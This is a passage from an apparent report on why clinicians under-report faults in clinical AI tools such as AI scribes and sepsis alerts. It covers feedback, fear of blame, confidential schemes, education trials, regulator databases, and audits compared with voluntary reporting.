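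Staff evidently preferred the binder, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the lectures and reminders. The binders were still there during the nine-month follow-up, yet reporting at the first hospital fell almost to its starting level. Staff probably need continued reminders to use even an easy form.

For AI tools, the most promising way to make reporting faster is to have the tool record the details automatically. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) points out that ordinary safety reports are not designed to preserve an AI tool's inputs, outputs, logs or version. If a "report this draft" button saved all of these, the doctor who found the wrong prednisolone dose would need to type only "I said 15, it wrote 50". Nobody appears to have tested whether such a button increases reporting.

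### No reply to the reporter

Only a fifth of the staff surveyed by Mahajan and colleagues said they always heard back after filing a report. In *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics*, 17% of the 66 people who had filed a Yellow Card report (about 11) were satisfied with the outcome. One had filed four reports over several years and received nothing beyond the first acknowledgement. Another had stopped after one report, doubting that anyone would take future concerns seriously. Respondents chose feedback more often than any other improvement, but according to the paper, the MHRA does not have to provide it.

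An automatic message is a poor substitute for specific feedback. Koskiniemi and colleagues found that Finnish staff disliked the "thank you" that their software sent because it did not tell them who was handling the report or what would change. In *Beyond the report*, maternity staff complained of stock answers such as "we are recruiting". A similar answer to a report about an AI scribe would be "please remember to check all drafts", which returns responsibility for the problem to the person who reported it.

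Supervisors may act on a report without telling the person who made it. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes a survey of 39 US surgeons and surgical trainees, in which about two-thirds said feedback on changes resulting from reports was poor. Yet 20 of the 24 senior surgeons believed that supervisors took action, compared with 8 of the 15 trainees. Trainees may see less of what happens after a report, so they probably have more to gain from a reply.

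The evidence that replying to reports increases reporting is weaker than the popularity of replies suggests. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) describes a Californian children's hospital with places for 39 trainee doctors, which introduced four measures for them in turn. In the third phase, a senior doctor thanked each person who reported a problem and explained what the hospital had done about it.

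| Phase | Average reports per month | Change from previous phase |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 0.6 | – |
| Extra teaching | 5.8 | +5.2 |
| Support from hospital leaders | 8.8 | +3.0 |
| Personal feedback | 12.3 | +3.5 |
| $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 | +4.3 |

Vijayan and Limon attribute the most significant increase to feedback, but their own averages show a larger rise after the teaching. The hospital had no comparison group, and it added each measure on top of the earlier ones. It had also asked every trainee for at least four reports a year and showed the monthly total to its board. Reports rose more than twentyfold, so the programme as a whole very probably worked, but nobody can tell how much of the increase came from feedback.

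Hospitals still have good reason to reply, because it takes little effort and reporters keep asking for it. A useful reply about the prednisolone letter might say that four other doctors had reported the same error, that the vendor was investigating, and that the software would highlight every dose in the meantime. The vendor's correction may take months, so the hospital should send an interim reply like this and follow up later.

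### Fear of blame and liability

A doctor who reports a wrong dose in an AI-drafted letter they signed is also reporting that they missed the error. Official guidance holds clinicians responsible for checking these drafts, so the doctor may expect the reviewer to treat the error as normal for an AI scribe and blame the doctor for failing to read the letter.

ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, which announces the organisation's top ten patient safety concerns for 2026, ranks the use of AI in diagnosis first, poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth, and a culture of blame eighth. The ranking combines data with expert judgement and does not measure how common blame is. ECRI also has a commercial interest, because in 2024 it bought a company that works on hospital culture.

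Other studies also suggest that fear of blame discourages reporting. Among the nurses in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 45% strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless as a reason for not reporting. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, two-thirds of both senior surgeons and trainees felt that filing a report means writing up the person rather than the problem. In *Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals*, a review of Ethiopian research, staff who feared administrative sanctions had 60% lower odds of reporting errors across four pooled studies. These associations don't establish that fear prevents reporting, and people who have never reported may also imagine harsher consequences than those who have.

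Some of the fear comes from experience. A Finnish employee who filed many reports told Koskiniemi and colleagues that a manager had asked what was wrong with them. Another said a manager from a different unit had pressed them to change a report. A hospital that treats frequent reporters as careless will soon get fewer reports from its most observant staff.

Vendors can be intimidating too. *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics* reports that one respondent received an angry email from a company representative after filing a report. Another described a letter from a supplier warning the laboratory not to discuss its problems with outsiders. These are a few comments from a volunteer sample, so they cannot show how often vendors do this. A hospital buying an AI tool could reduce the risk by refusing any contract term that restricts safety reports.

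Clinicians also worry about legal liability. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect physicians when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to bear responsibility when they require physicians to use a product that causes harm. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case in which the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities was not liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors.

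Those proposals deal with harm from following AI advice, but rejecting it also carries risk. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert as a false alarm and the patient deteriorates, a lawyer can point to the alert in the record. An earlier report that the tool raised too many false alarms might help the doctor by showing a reason to doubt it. But if the doctor had followed the alert and harmed the patient, the same report could suggest that they relied on a tool they knew to be faulty. A doctor who is unsure how a court would read a report has some reason not to write one.

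A liability shield might remove part of this reason to keep quiet, though there is no evidence yet that it would increase reporting. If the shield covered only physicians who used a tool as intended, someone who had used a chat assistant for an unapproved purpose would still have reason not to report.

### Confidential and non-punitive schemes

Aviation is the usual model for reporting without punishment. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to the space agency NASA, not to the aviation regulator. NASA's analysts may contact the reporter for details before removing the name and other identifying information. The regulator does not use the report against the person who filed it. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets a few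 other conditions. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The scheme gives pilots who have made a mistake a reason to report it promptly. A hospital could do something similar by promising not to discipline doctors who report, within a few days, that they signed a faulty AI draft. The promise would not cover doctors who knowingly approved drafts without reading them.

Confidentiality is only part of aviation's reporting model. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* that other high-risk industries aim to investigate reports, act promptly and reply to frontline staff. Hospitals have focused on collecting and classifying large numbers of reports. A hospital that copied aviation's confidentiality without its investigations would protect reporters better but might not learn more from their reports.

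*AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes a blameless review designed for AI, modelled on the conferences where surgeons go through cases that ended badly, reconstruct what happened and decide what to change. For the prednisolone letter, the doctor, the pharmacist and someone who understands the scribe would look at the recording, the draft and the screen on which the doctor approved it. They might find that the screen showed the dose in small type below a long summary, which a reviewer looking only for a careless doctor would miss.

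In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 59% of the nurses thought an explicit no-blame policy would help them report, and almost as many favoured an anonymous or confidential option. These figures reflect the nurses' expectations and do not measure whether they reported more after a hospital changed its policy.

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it can limit accountability. A patient who received the wrong dose has a claim to know what happened. A manager who never learns names cannot see that one doctor keeps signing drafts without reading them, and a vendor could escape public attention if every report about its product stayed secret. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate. Some of the Finnish managers could not tell which patient a report concerned, and a few wanted to know who had sent it.

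Careful design can meet much of this objection. As in ECRI's reporting network, investigators can know who sent a report without making the name public. The hospital can still tell the patient about any harm, name the faulty product and act against recklessness. Some people whose carelessness deserves a response will still avoid one. Hospitals accept this in the hope of learning about many more faults, but it is worthwhile only if they use what they learn.

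### Challenging a tool or its roll-out

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, disagreed with a sepsis alert for a woman with failing kidneys. The protocol required a large dose of intravenous fluid, which Hart feared would overload her body. The charge nurse told Hart to follow the protocol. According to Scientific American, a physician overheard and changed the treatment, and the patient received a drug to raise her blood pressure instead of the fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion. The hospital would not comment on the case.

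In both versions, a nurse's objection failed until someone more senior agreed with it. Neither version mentions a written report. If nobody filed one, the hospital lost the chance to learn that its protocol did not allow for kidney failure. The fault may have been in that protocol rather than the alert, since the woman could have had sepsis and still needed less fluid.

Many US nurses say they have little power to disagree with AI. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, 60% of more than 2,300 nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports that 40% of respondents could not override algorithms' predictions about patients' outcomes. The union campaigns on this issue and surveyed its own members, so the figures probably overstate the problem among nurses generally. The union wants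 nurses who disregard automated advice to be protected from discipline, according to Euronews.

UC Davis Health in California planned to put BioButtons, wearable sensors that track vital signs, on patients in a bone marrow transplant unit. Before the roll-out began, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion. The nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and that the nurses felt they were seen as resistant to technology.

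The hospital stopped using the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe had noticed something similar on the ward. The nurses' objections may have contributed to the decision, but there is no evidence that they did. If they did, telling the nurses would have been an easy way to show that raising a concern was worth the effort.

Few experiments have tested how junior staff challenge AI. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians treated simulated patients using an AI tool that sometimes gave unsafe advice. Junior physicians referred decisions to someone else more often than senior ones did, and unsafe advice led to more referrals than safe advice. But colleagues could also persuade a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. Asking a senior colleague is therefore a useful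 safeguard only if that colleague is willing to doubt the tool.

Speaking up may be harder on a real ward than in a simulation. In the General Medical Council's 2025 survey of British trainees and trainers, 21% of trainees had hesitated at least once in the past year to escalate a patient's care, according to Healthcare Management's *Fifth of trainee doctors feel hesitant about escalating patient care*. The share was nearly a third in some specialties, including surgery and emergency medicine. Trainees who hesitate to call a consultant about a sick patient are unlikely to be more willing to report a faulty AI scribe that the consultant likes.

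Nurses who do not feel able to speak up about a tool may ignore it instead. Dismissing a bad alert without reporting it protects one patient but does not get the tool fixed. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital for *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*. About a third belonged to a group that resisted AI alerts. These nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and felt least safe voicing concerns in their team. The survey measured intentions at one time and did not cover reporting.

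Hospitals could collect reports when staff override alerts. If a nurse who dismissed an alert could choose "wrong for this patient" and add "on dialysis", someone outside the ward could look for repeated reasons. The nurse would not have to persuade the manager who introduced the tool. The protocol would also need to state that a nurse may pause the automated recommendation while a doctor reviews it, because a reason box is little use to someone who cannot override the alert.

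### Trials of education

The strongest evidence on raising reporting comes from trials about medicines. *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in northern Portugal that randomised groups of physicians by area. It assigned 1,388 physicians to one-hour educational visits and 5,063 to a control group. The visits were based on gaps in training that an earlier study had identified. Reporting rose about tenfold, although the true increase could plausibly be from fourfold to 27-fold.

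Before the visits, physicians in the visited areas filed only 7.6 reports per 1,000 physicians a year, or one per physician every 130 years. The visits added about 90 reports per 1,000, which raised the rate to roughly one per physician every ten years. For a group of 1,388 physicians, that is an increase from about 11 reports a year to 136. Most physicians still filed none, but a safety team could learn much more from 136 reports than from 11.

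Later trials tested other formats. *Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues, 2012) compared workshops with telephone interviews, again in northern Portugal. At the workshops, physicians practised by filling in the reporting form for a real case. *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) tested group sessions in Spain, with printed material and a reporting form.

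| Trial | Method | Reporting compared with no intervention | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiras and colleagues | One-hour visit | About 10 times as high | Strongest in the first 4 months, still detectable at 12 |
| Herdeiro and colleagues | Workshop with a practice report | About 4 times as high over 20 months | More than a year |
| Herdeiro and colleagues | Telephone interview | Almost unchanged over 20 months | First 4 months only |
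| Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues | Group session and printed material | 2.3 times as high in the first 4 months | Gone in the next 4 |

The Spanish physicians had already been reporting nearly four times as often as the Portuguese group visited in 2004, which may explain the smaller effect. Low attendance also limited the results. Only about 54% of the Spanish hospital physicians and 61% of those in primary care took part. In the Portuguese workshop and telephone trial, 200 of the 1,472 physicians assigned to either method took part. The analysis counted everyone assigned, so the workshop probably had a larger effect on those who attended. The workshop's published margin of error, from 3.86 to 4.08 times, looks too narrow for 438 physicians who seldom report, so the fourfold figure is best treated as approximate.

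A systematic review summarised in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* found that traditional education raised reporting rates about 4.4-fold on average. Combining several methods raised them 9.3-fold on average, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit, so there is no firm basis for telling hospitals that a combination will work better than traditional education alone.

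### What carries over to AI faults

Nobody appears to have published a trial of ways to get clinicians to report more AI faults. The medicine trials still support letting people complete a practice report and repeating the session before its effect fades. A hospital could hold a short session when it launches a scribe and another every four to six months, perhaps when the vendor releases a major update. The Ethiopian studies pooled in *Prevalence and its associated factors of medical error reporting among healthcare professionals* also linked training with more reporting of medical errors, which are more like AI faults than side effects are. But these studies did not randomise anyone, and staff who choose training may already be keener to report.

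The size of the effect may not carry over to AI tools. A physician may see a reportable side effect only occasionally, whereas someone using an AI scribe may correct several faults a day. A tenfold rise from one report a week would be much harder to absorb than a tenfold rise from one a decade. Patients may also complain about side effects, while an AI fault can sit unnoticed in a letter, and training that raises willingness to report will not help a doctor who has not seen the fault.

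Training on reporting problems with AI tools also goes out of date faster than training on reporting drug reactions. A physician can send suspected reactions to any medicine to the same national centre, but software updates and rule changes can soon make what a workshop taught about an AI tool out of date.

A trial of ways to increase reporting of AI faults would need a better measure than the number of reports, which would also rise if the software became worse. Researchers could randomise clinics to receive a workshop, a one-sentence form with automatic capture, or neither. They could then check a sample of notes against recordings in every clinic and calculate what share of the potentially harmful faults staff had reported. This would take more work than counting reports.

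### Whether more reports would overwhelm reviewers

Hospitals already receive more reports than they use well. A typical US hospital gets thousands a year, many of them about similar events or lower-risk problems, according to Seferian and colleagues. In the studies they cite, only 32% to 65% of reports contained useful information about the working conditions behind an incident. Koskiniemi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which just 3% of reported incidents resulted in written advice on preventing a repeat.

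AI tools could make this worse. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes (2025)* analysed clinicians' comments about AI scribes at one institution and found that many had nothing to do with safety. Reviewers who spend their time on complaints about headings may get to a report of a wrong dose too late.

The medicine trials give mixed evidence on whether the extra reports that training brings in are trivial. In the trial by Figueiras and colleagues, serious reactions made up more than half of reports at the start but only about a third of the additional ones. Even so, reports of serious reactions rose about sixfold. In the workshops that Herdeiro and colleagues tested, reports of serious reactions rose faster than reports overall. Training can therefore bring in more of the reports a safety team most needs, though the team may have to read more minor ones to find them.

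Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, would reduce the time needed for review. Suppose a hospital receives 300 reports about its scribe in a month and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, or 50 hours in total. If reporters have marked 20 as potentially serious, the reviewer can read those on the day they arrive. Software could sort the other 280 into 25 groups by type of error, and the reviewer could read three from each. The reviewer would then read 95 reports in about 16 hours.

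This saves time at some risk. A reporter may not realise that an error is serious, and software may group an unusual fault with harmless ones. Reading a few extra reports at random would catch some of these mistakes. The hospital should also keep the reports it does not read in full, because a later injury may show that they were important.

Hospitals can also ask for fewer kinds of report. In the SAFE Loop, which Seferian and colleagues developed at a Los Angeles hospital, nurses help choose one type of medication problem for their ward to focus on. They learn to write more informative reports and file them for three months, with an emphasis on near misses. Investigators interview them briefly, and ward staff hear what contributed to the problem and what will change. In early tests, the method proved practical and nurses liked it. A trial on 20 wards was under way in 2025.

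A ward using an AI scribe could ask staff to report wrong drug doses for three months, then missing allergies. Staff would still report any other fault that could seriously harm someone. This approach limits the workload and guarantees staff a reply, but it depends on choosing the right errors to track, and a new kind of error could appear while nobody is looking for it.

Thresholds can also save work. A hospital might investigate one report of a potentially dangerous dose immediately, but wait for ten reports of a misspelt clinic name. But if a vendor updates a scribe every fortnight and each version attracts six reports of the same misspelling, no version reaches ten, so the hospital should count reports both for each version and across all of them. *The Yellow Card Scheme for laboratory medicine in vitro diagnostics* explains that laboratories have a similar difficulty with test chemicals,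 because a supplier may replace a faulty batch before enough people have reported it.

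## How missing reports affect oversight

A regulator that receives few reports about an AI tool may have few problems to deal with, or may be missing most of them. Specialists often suspect the latter, and reports do go missing on a large scale. Clinicians' low awareness of the reporting routes, which specialists often blame, accounts for only part of the loss.

### British counts for AI scribes

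When Pulse asked in 2025, the MHRA searched its Yellow Card database and found no adverse incident reports about AI scribes. It later told HSJ (2026), a trade publication for health service managers, that it had received five in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. The MHRA said these concerned incorrectly captured information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. If the two searches used the same method, most or all of the five reports arrived after the MHRA had publicly urged GPs to report AI inaccuracies, so the response was very small.

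Five reports in a year is also few for tools in wide use. Even at a tenth of the hallucination rate that Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues measured, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would receive about five significant hallucinated sentences in four weeks. Not all of them would meet the MHRA's definition of an adverse incident, but a single user could plausibly see as many possible incidents in a few months as were reported nationwide in a year.

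Experts quoted in HSJ's 26 May article *Regulator ‘missing many AI incidents’* said many healthcare providers did not know about the regulator's system or were too busy to use it. Hugh Harvey, founder of the consultancy Hardian Health, blamed a lack of awareness and the "friction" involved in reporting.

HSJ found one source of that friction when it searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 scribe vendors registered with NHS England and found only three. The MHRA said people could fill out a separate form for the others, and added all 20 after HSJ asked about them. Until then, an awareness campaign would have sent more doctors to an incomplete list. A GP who looked up their scribe there would probably not have found it, and might reasonably have concluded that the scheme did not cover it.

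It is hard to tell whether the longer list has helped, because the MHRA's guidance of July 2026 then excluded plain scribes from medical device law. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device. A fall in Yellow Card reports about scribes could now reflect that exclusion rather than fewer faults in the software. The same article reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses, so faults were coming to light outside the regulator's scheme.

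According to *AI and Patient Safety*, a page by RLDatix, which sells incident reporting software, England's national incident service files AI incidents under "IT issues", together with broken laptops and failed servers, so nobody can count them separately. HSSIB found that formal reporting routes also did not reliably capture safety lessons from hospitals' electronic prescribing systems, although work to improve the national system was under way.

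The MHRA evidently regards the problem as unsolved. In its *Patient safety essay competition* for 2026, it asks medical and pharmacy students for practical ways to improve the detection and reporting of AI-related events.

### Why a low count is hard to interpret

The number of reports depends on how many faults occur and what share of them staff report. Five reports could mean five faults, all reported, or 5,000 faults, with one in 1,000 reported. To tell which, a regulator needs a separate estimate of the number of faults, for example from checking a sample of notes against recordings. It also needs to know how often people used the tool.

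A change in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. Reports about scribes could have risen from none to five because more doctors were using them, because the MHRA's appeal reached a few GPs, or because an update made one product worse.

Missing reports can also lead regulators to focus on the wrong product. Suppose hospitals use each of two AI scribes 10,000 times. The first produces 100 faults, and its vendor encourages feedback, so staff report 5% of them. The second produces 300 faults, and staff report 1%. The regulator receives five reports about the first scribe and three about the second, so it may investigate the safer one first, which would give that scribe's vendor a reason to stop encouraging feedback.

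Britain's national commission on AI regulation wants the public to be able to search for adverse incidents involving specific AI devices, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Hospitals could use such a list when choosing a product. But without usage figures, a product that nobody reports would look like the safest.

### Reports about AI devices in the United States

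The FDA's MAUDE database holds many more reports, but few of them help to judge whether an AI tool is safe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes in laboratory samples and the other is a home blood glucose monitor, so neither has much in common with a sepsis alert or a tool that reads scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar concentration, with 489 adverse events involving only 36 devices, 5.2% of those examined.

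Many reports also lack basic facts, and Babic and colleagues found that reports about AI devices were less complete than reports about devices in general:

| Information | Missing from reports on AI devices | Missing from reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Location is especially important for AI because a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If five reports about missed fractures all came from a hospital with a new scanner, someone reading MAUDE could not tell.

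The reports seldom establish what the AI did. Two of the 943 were coded as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but the details didn't suggest that the device was responsible for either. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly gave a negative result for a patient who later needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst. By contrast, a remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, which Babic and colleagues point out could be fatal if it happened again.

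*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may have concerned any part of the device, and some may have involved the AI without the person who filed the report realising it.

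Reuters also examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports about it in roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether the AI was at fault, and surgeons may have used the system more. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a link.

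Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 US reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. A complete record would probably contain more near misses than injuries. US law does not require hospitals to report near misses, so better awareness of legal duties would not close this gap.

Even counting the reports is difficult, because regulators' databases have no code for AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* reports that entries had to be screened by hand and that the text-analysis software tested was not accurate enough. Different searches can therefore give different answers. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists 244 stand-alone AI devices, in ten product categories, that had never had an adverse event report or a recall. One category covers 83 tools that alert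 radiologists to urgent scans, but Babic and colleagues' data include two reports in that category, which is still remarkably few.

Hardian Health considers three explanations for the lack of recorded failures: nobody uses the devices, they never fail, or nobody reports their failures. It favours the third, with good reason, since hospitals have bought many of these tools and no image reader is perfect. But ignorance or neglect may not explain every missing report, since a manufacturer may regard an occasional miss as within specification.

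A long list of reports can be a sign of diligence. The maker of RayStation, software for planning radiotherapy, reported small issues to the FDA more than 90 times, according to Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises companies on device regulation. Hardian Health presents this as a model for other manufacturers.

### Whether reports lead to corrections

The closest evidence on whether reports lead to action comes from Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched for MAUDE reports about 903 AI devices and for safety notices that manufacturers had issued about them in 18 European countries. They then compared both with recalls, which in the United States include corrections as well as withdrawals.

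| Warning found | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE report and safety notice | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Safety notice only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE report only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

Devices with only a MAUDE report were about six times as likely to have had a recall as devices with neither a report nor a safety notice, so reports seem to be informative. But the comparison does not show that the reports came before the recalls or prompted them. News of a recall can lead people to file reports, and a widely used device is likely to have more reports and more recalls. A safety notice may also announce the same correction as the recall.

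The table also weakens the claim that oversight depends on reports, since 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching MAUDE report. Some manufacturers presumably found the fault through their own tests or through complaints that never reached the FDA. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may also have missed some reports.

MedTech Dive describes a 2025 study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Staff are least familiar with a tool in its first year, so a hospital that waits until the tool is in use to explain how to report problems may miss the period when reports are most useful.

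It is hard to find a documented case in which a clinician's report led to the correction of an AI tool. Two cases that Reuters examined show how reports can end without a correction. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed them all and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed. Another report claimed that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus. The tool's owner said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

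The companies may be right, but outsiders cannot check. Vendors can also correct software without saying why, so some reports may have led to fixes without any public record that they did.

### The arithmetic of lost reports

Clinicians fail to report device problems for several separate reasons. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, names three: not connecting the event with the device, not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting. A simple formula shows how such losses combine:

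reports = uses × fault rate × share noticed × share attributed and judged reportable × share who know a route × share who file

The values below are invented. The assumption that clinicians notice 40% of faults is optimistic, since only 25% to 35% of physicians caught each error in the patient-message simulation.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the tool | – | 100,000 |
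| Uses with a fault | 1% | 1,000 |
| Faults someone notices | 40% | 400 |
| Faults that person attributes to the tool and judges reportable | 50% | 200 |
| Faults seen by someone who knows a route | 30% | 60 |
| Reports filed | 20% | 12 |

If everyone knew how to report a fault, the number of reports would rise from 12 to 40, but 960 of the 1,000 faults would still go unreported, 600 of them because nobody noticed them.

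Perfecting a different stage, and leaving the others alone, would give these results:

| Change | Reports |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Staff attribute and judge every noticed fault correctly | 24 |
| Staff notice every fault | 30 |
| Everyone knows a route | 40 |
| Everyone who knows a route files | 60 |

Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. A hospital should start with the share that is cheapest to improve. Awareness is a good candidate, because telling staff about a form costs much less than teaching them to spot missing symptoms.

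A few extra reports can also make a reviewer much more likely to recognise a repeated fault. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults are the same wrong dose, and a reviewer needs three reports to recognise the pattern. If 30% of staff know how to report a fault, the reviewer has about a 12% chance of receiving three reports. If all staff knew, the chance would be about 77%, even though they would still report only 4 of the 100 wrong doses.

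That benefit depends on the reports reaching the same person. If staff divided them evenly among the hospital, the vendor and the regulator, and these organizations didn't share them, each would have only about a 15% chance of receiving three reports. Teaching staff more reporting routes without connecting those routes could remove most of the benefit.

The stages probably also affect one another, which the formula ignores. Clinicians who have never learned a route may be less interested in reporting. If they filed only 5% of the time after learning one, full awareness would produce 19 reports, not 40. But a session that teaches the route might also help staff recognise AI faults. If it raised the share attributed and judged reportable from 50% to 75%, full awareness would produce 60 reports.

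Clinicians are probably more willing to report a dangerous dose than a misspelt name, so a high proportion of the missing reports may concern trivial faults. But some dangerous faults, such as an omitted allergy, are hard to notice, and a safety team most needs reports of these.

### The case for testing and monitoring instead

Some safety specialists think hospitals should rely less on voluntary reporting, no matter how many people know about it. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health argues in Healthcare Innovation that people are generally not very good at tasks that demand constant vigilance. Reporting depends on that vigilance. In the invented example, a campaign to publicize the reporting forms could not uncover the 600 faults that nobody noticed, but someone checking the notes against recordings could find them.

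Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Sixty-seven of the recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians who copied harmful advice into a record presumably did not recognise it as a fault, so they would have had nothing to report.

The audit measured hazards rather than injuries. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators considered related to the AI. An audit can therefore find many faults without showing how much they affect patients.

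Some faults cannot be detected from a single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been right, because it left a 20% chance of that. But if the tool gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are too high, and only someone who compares predictions with outcomes for the whole group can see this. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a real case in which a prediction model used across the Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time.

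Audits can also be efficient. If a reviewer in the invented example checked 1,000 of the 100,000 notes and caught every fault, they would find about ten, nearly as many as the 12 staff reported from all 100,000. The audit would also give the hospital an estimate of the fault rate, probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. At five minutes a note, the work would take about 83 hours.

Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, wants automated dashboards and audits to become standard and to trigger regulatory review where necessary. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates when they change a tool's training data or the conditions in which people use it. Both proposals would give regulators information that does not depend on busy clinicians filing reports.

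Few hospitals seem to have reached that point. Most of the monitoring Chow and colleagues found in radiology involved manually comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports, and automated methods were much less common. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. These figures are several years old, and practice may have improved.

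Comparing the AI with the radiologist's report also fails to catch errors that both make. If both miss a tumour, they agree, and the check records a success. One proposed alternative is to compare the tool with two similar models and look for disagreement, though all three could make the same mistake. Another uses control limits, a technique from manufacturing, to raise an alarm when the tool's results move outside their normal range. If a hospital sets that range from the tool's first months in use, a fault present from the first day will look normal.

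Regulators may also lack the staff to do more. Former and current employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left after cuts in early 2025. The unit's work had included checking whether algorithms got worse over time.

### What each method finds

Reports are more likely than audits to reveal a fault that is rare but conspicuous. Suppose an AI scribe inserts part of another patient's history into five of a hospital's 100,000 notes. An audit of 1,000 of those notes would have about a 5% chance of including one of the errors. If the errors are so striking that staff report 40% of them, the hospital has about a 92% chance of receiving at least one report.

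| Method | What it finds that the others tend to miss | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' reports | Rare, striking or unforeseen faults, and problems with how staff use the tool | Errors nobody notices, gradual decline, and the true fault rate |
| Repeated tests with known answers | Errors that an update introduces, before they reach a patient | Errors the test's designers did not think of, and local conditions |
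| Audit of a random sample | Omissions and errors that users accepted, and the fault rate | Rare faults |
| Automated monitoring | Sudden changes or slow drift across thousands of uses | Errors present from the start, and whether a particular result was wrong |

The methods work better together. When the pharmacist reports the prednisolone letter, the hospital can add recordings of "fifteen" and "fifty" to its regular tests and search earlier letters for the same mistake. Audits also make the reports easier to interpret. If the hospital estimates from an audit that about 1,000 faults occurred in a year when staff filed 12 reports, it knows that staff report roughly one fault in 80. If reports rise to 40 the following year while the audited fault rate and the number of notes stay the same, the hospital can conclude that reporting has improved and the scribe has not become worse.
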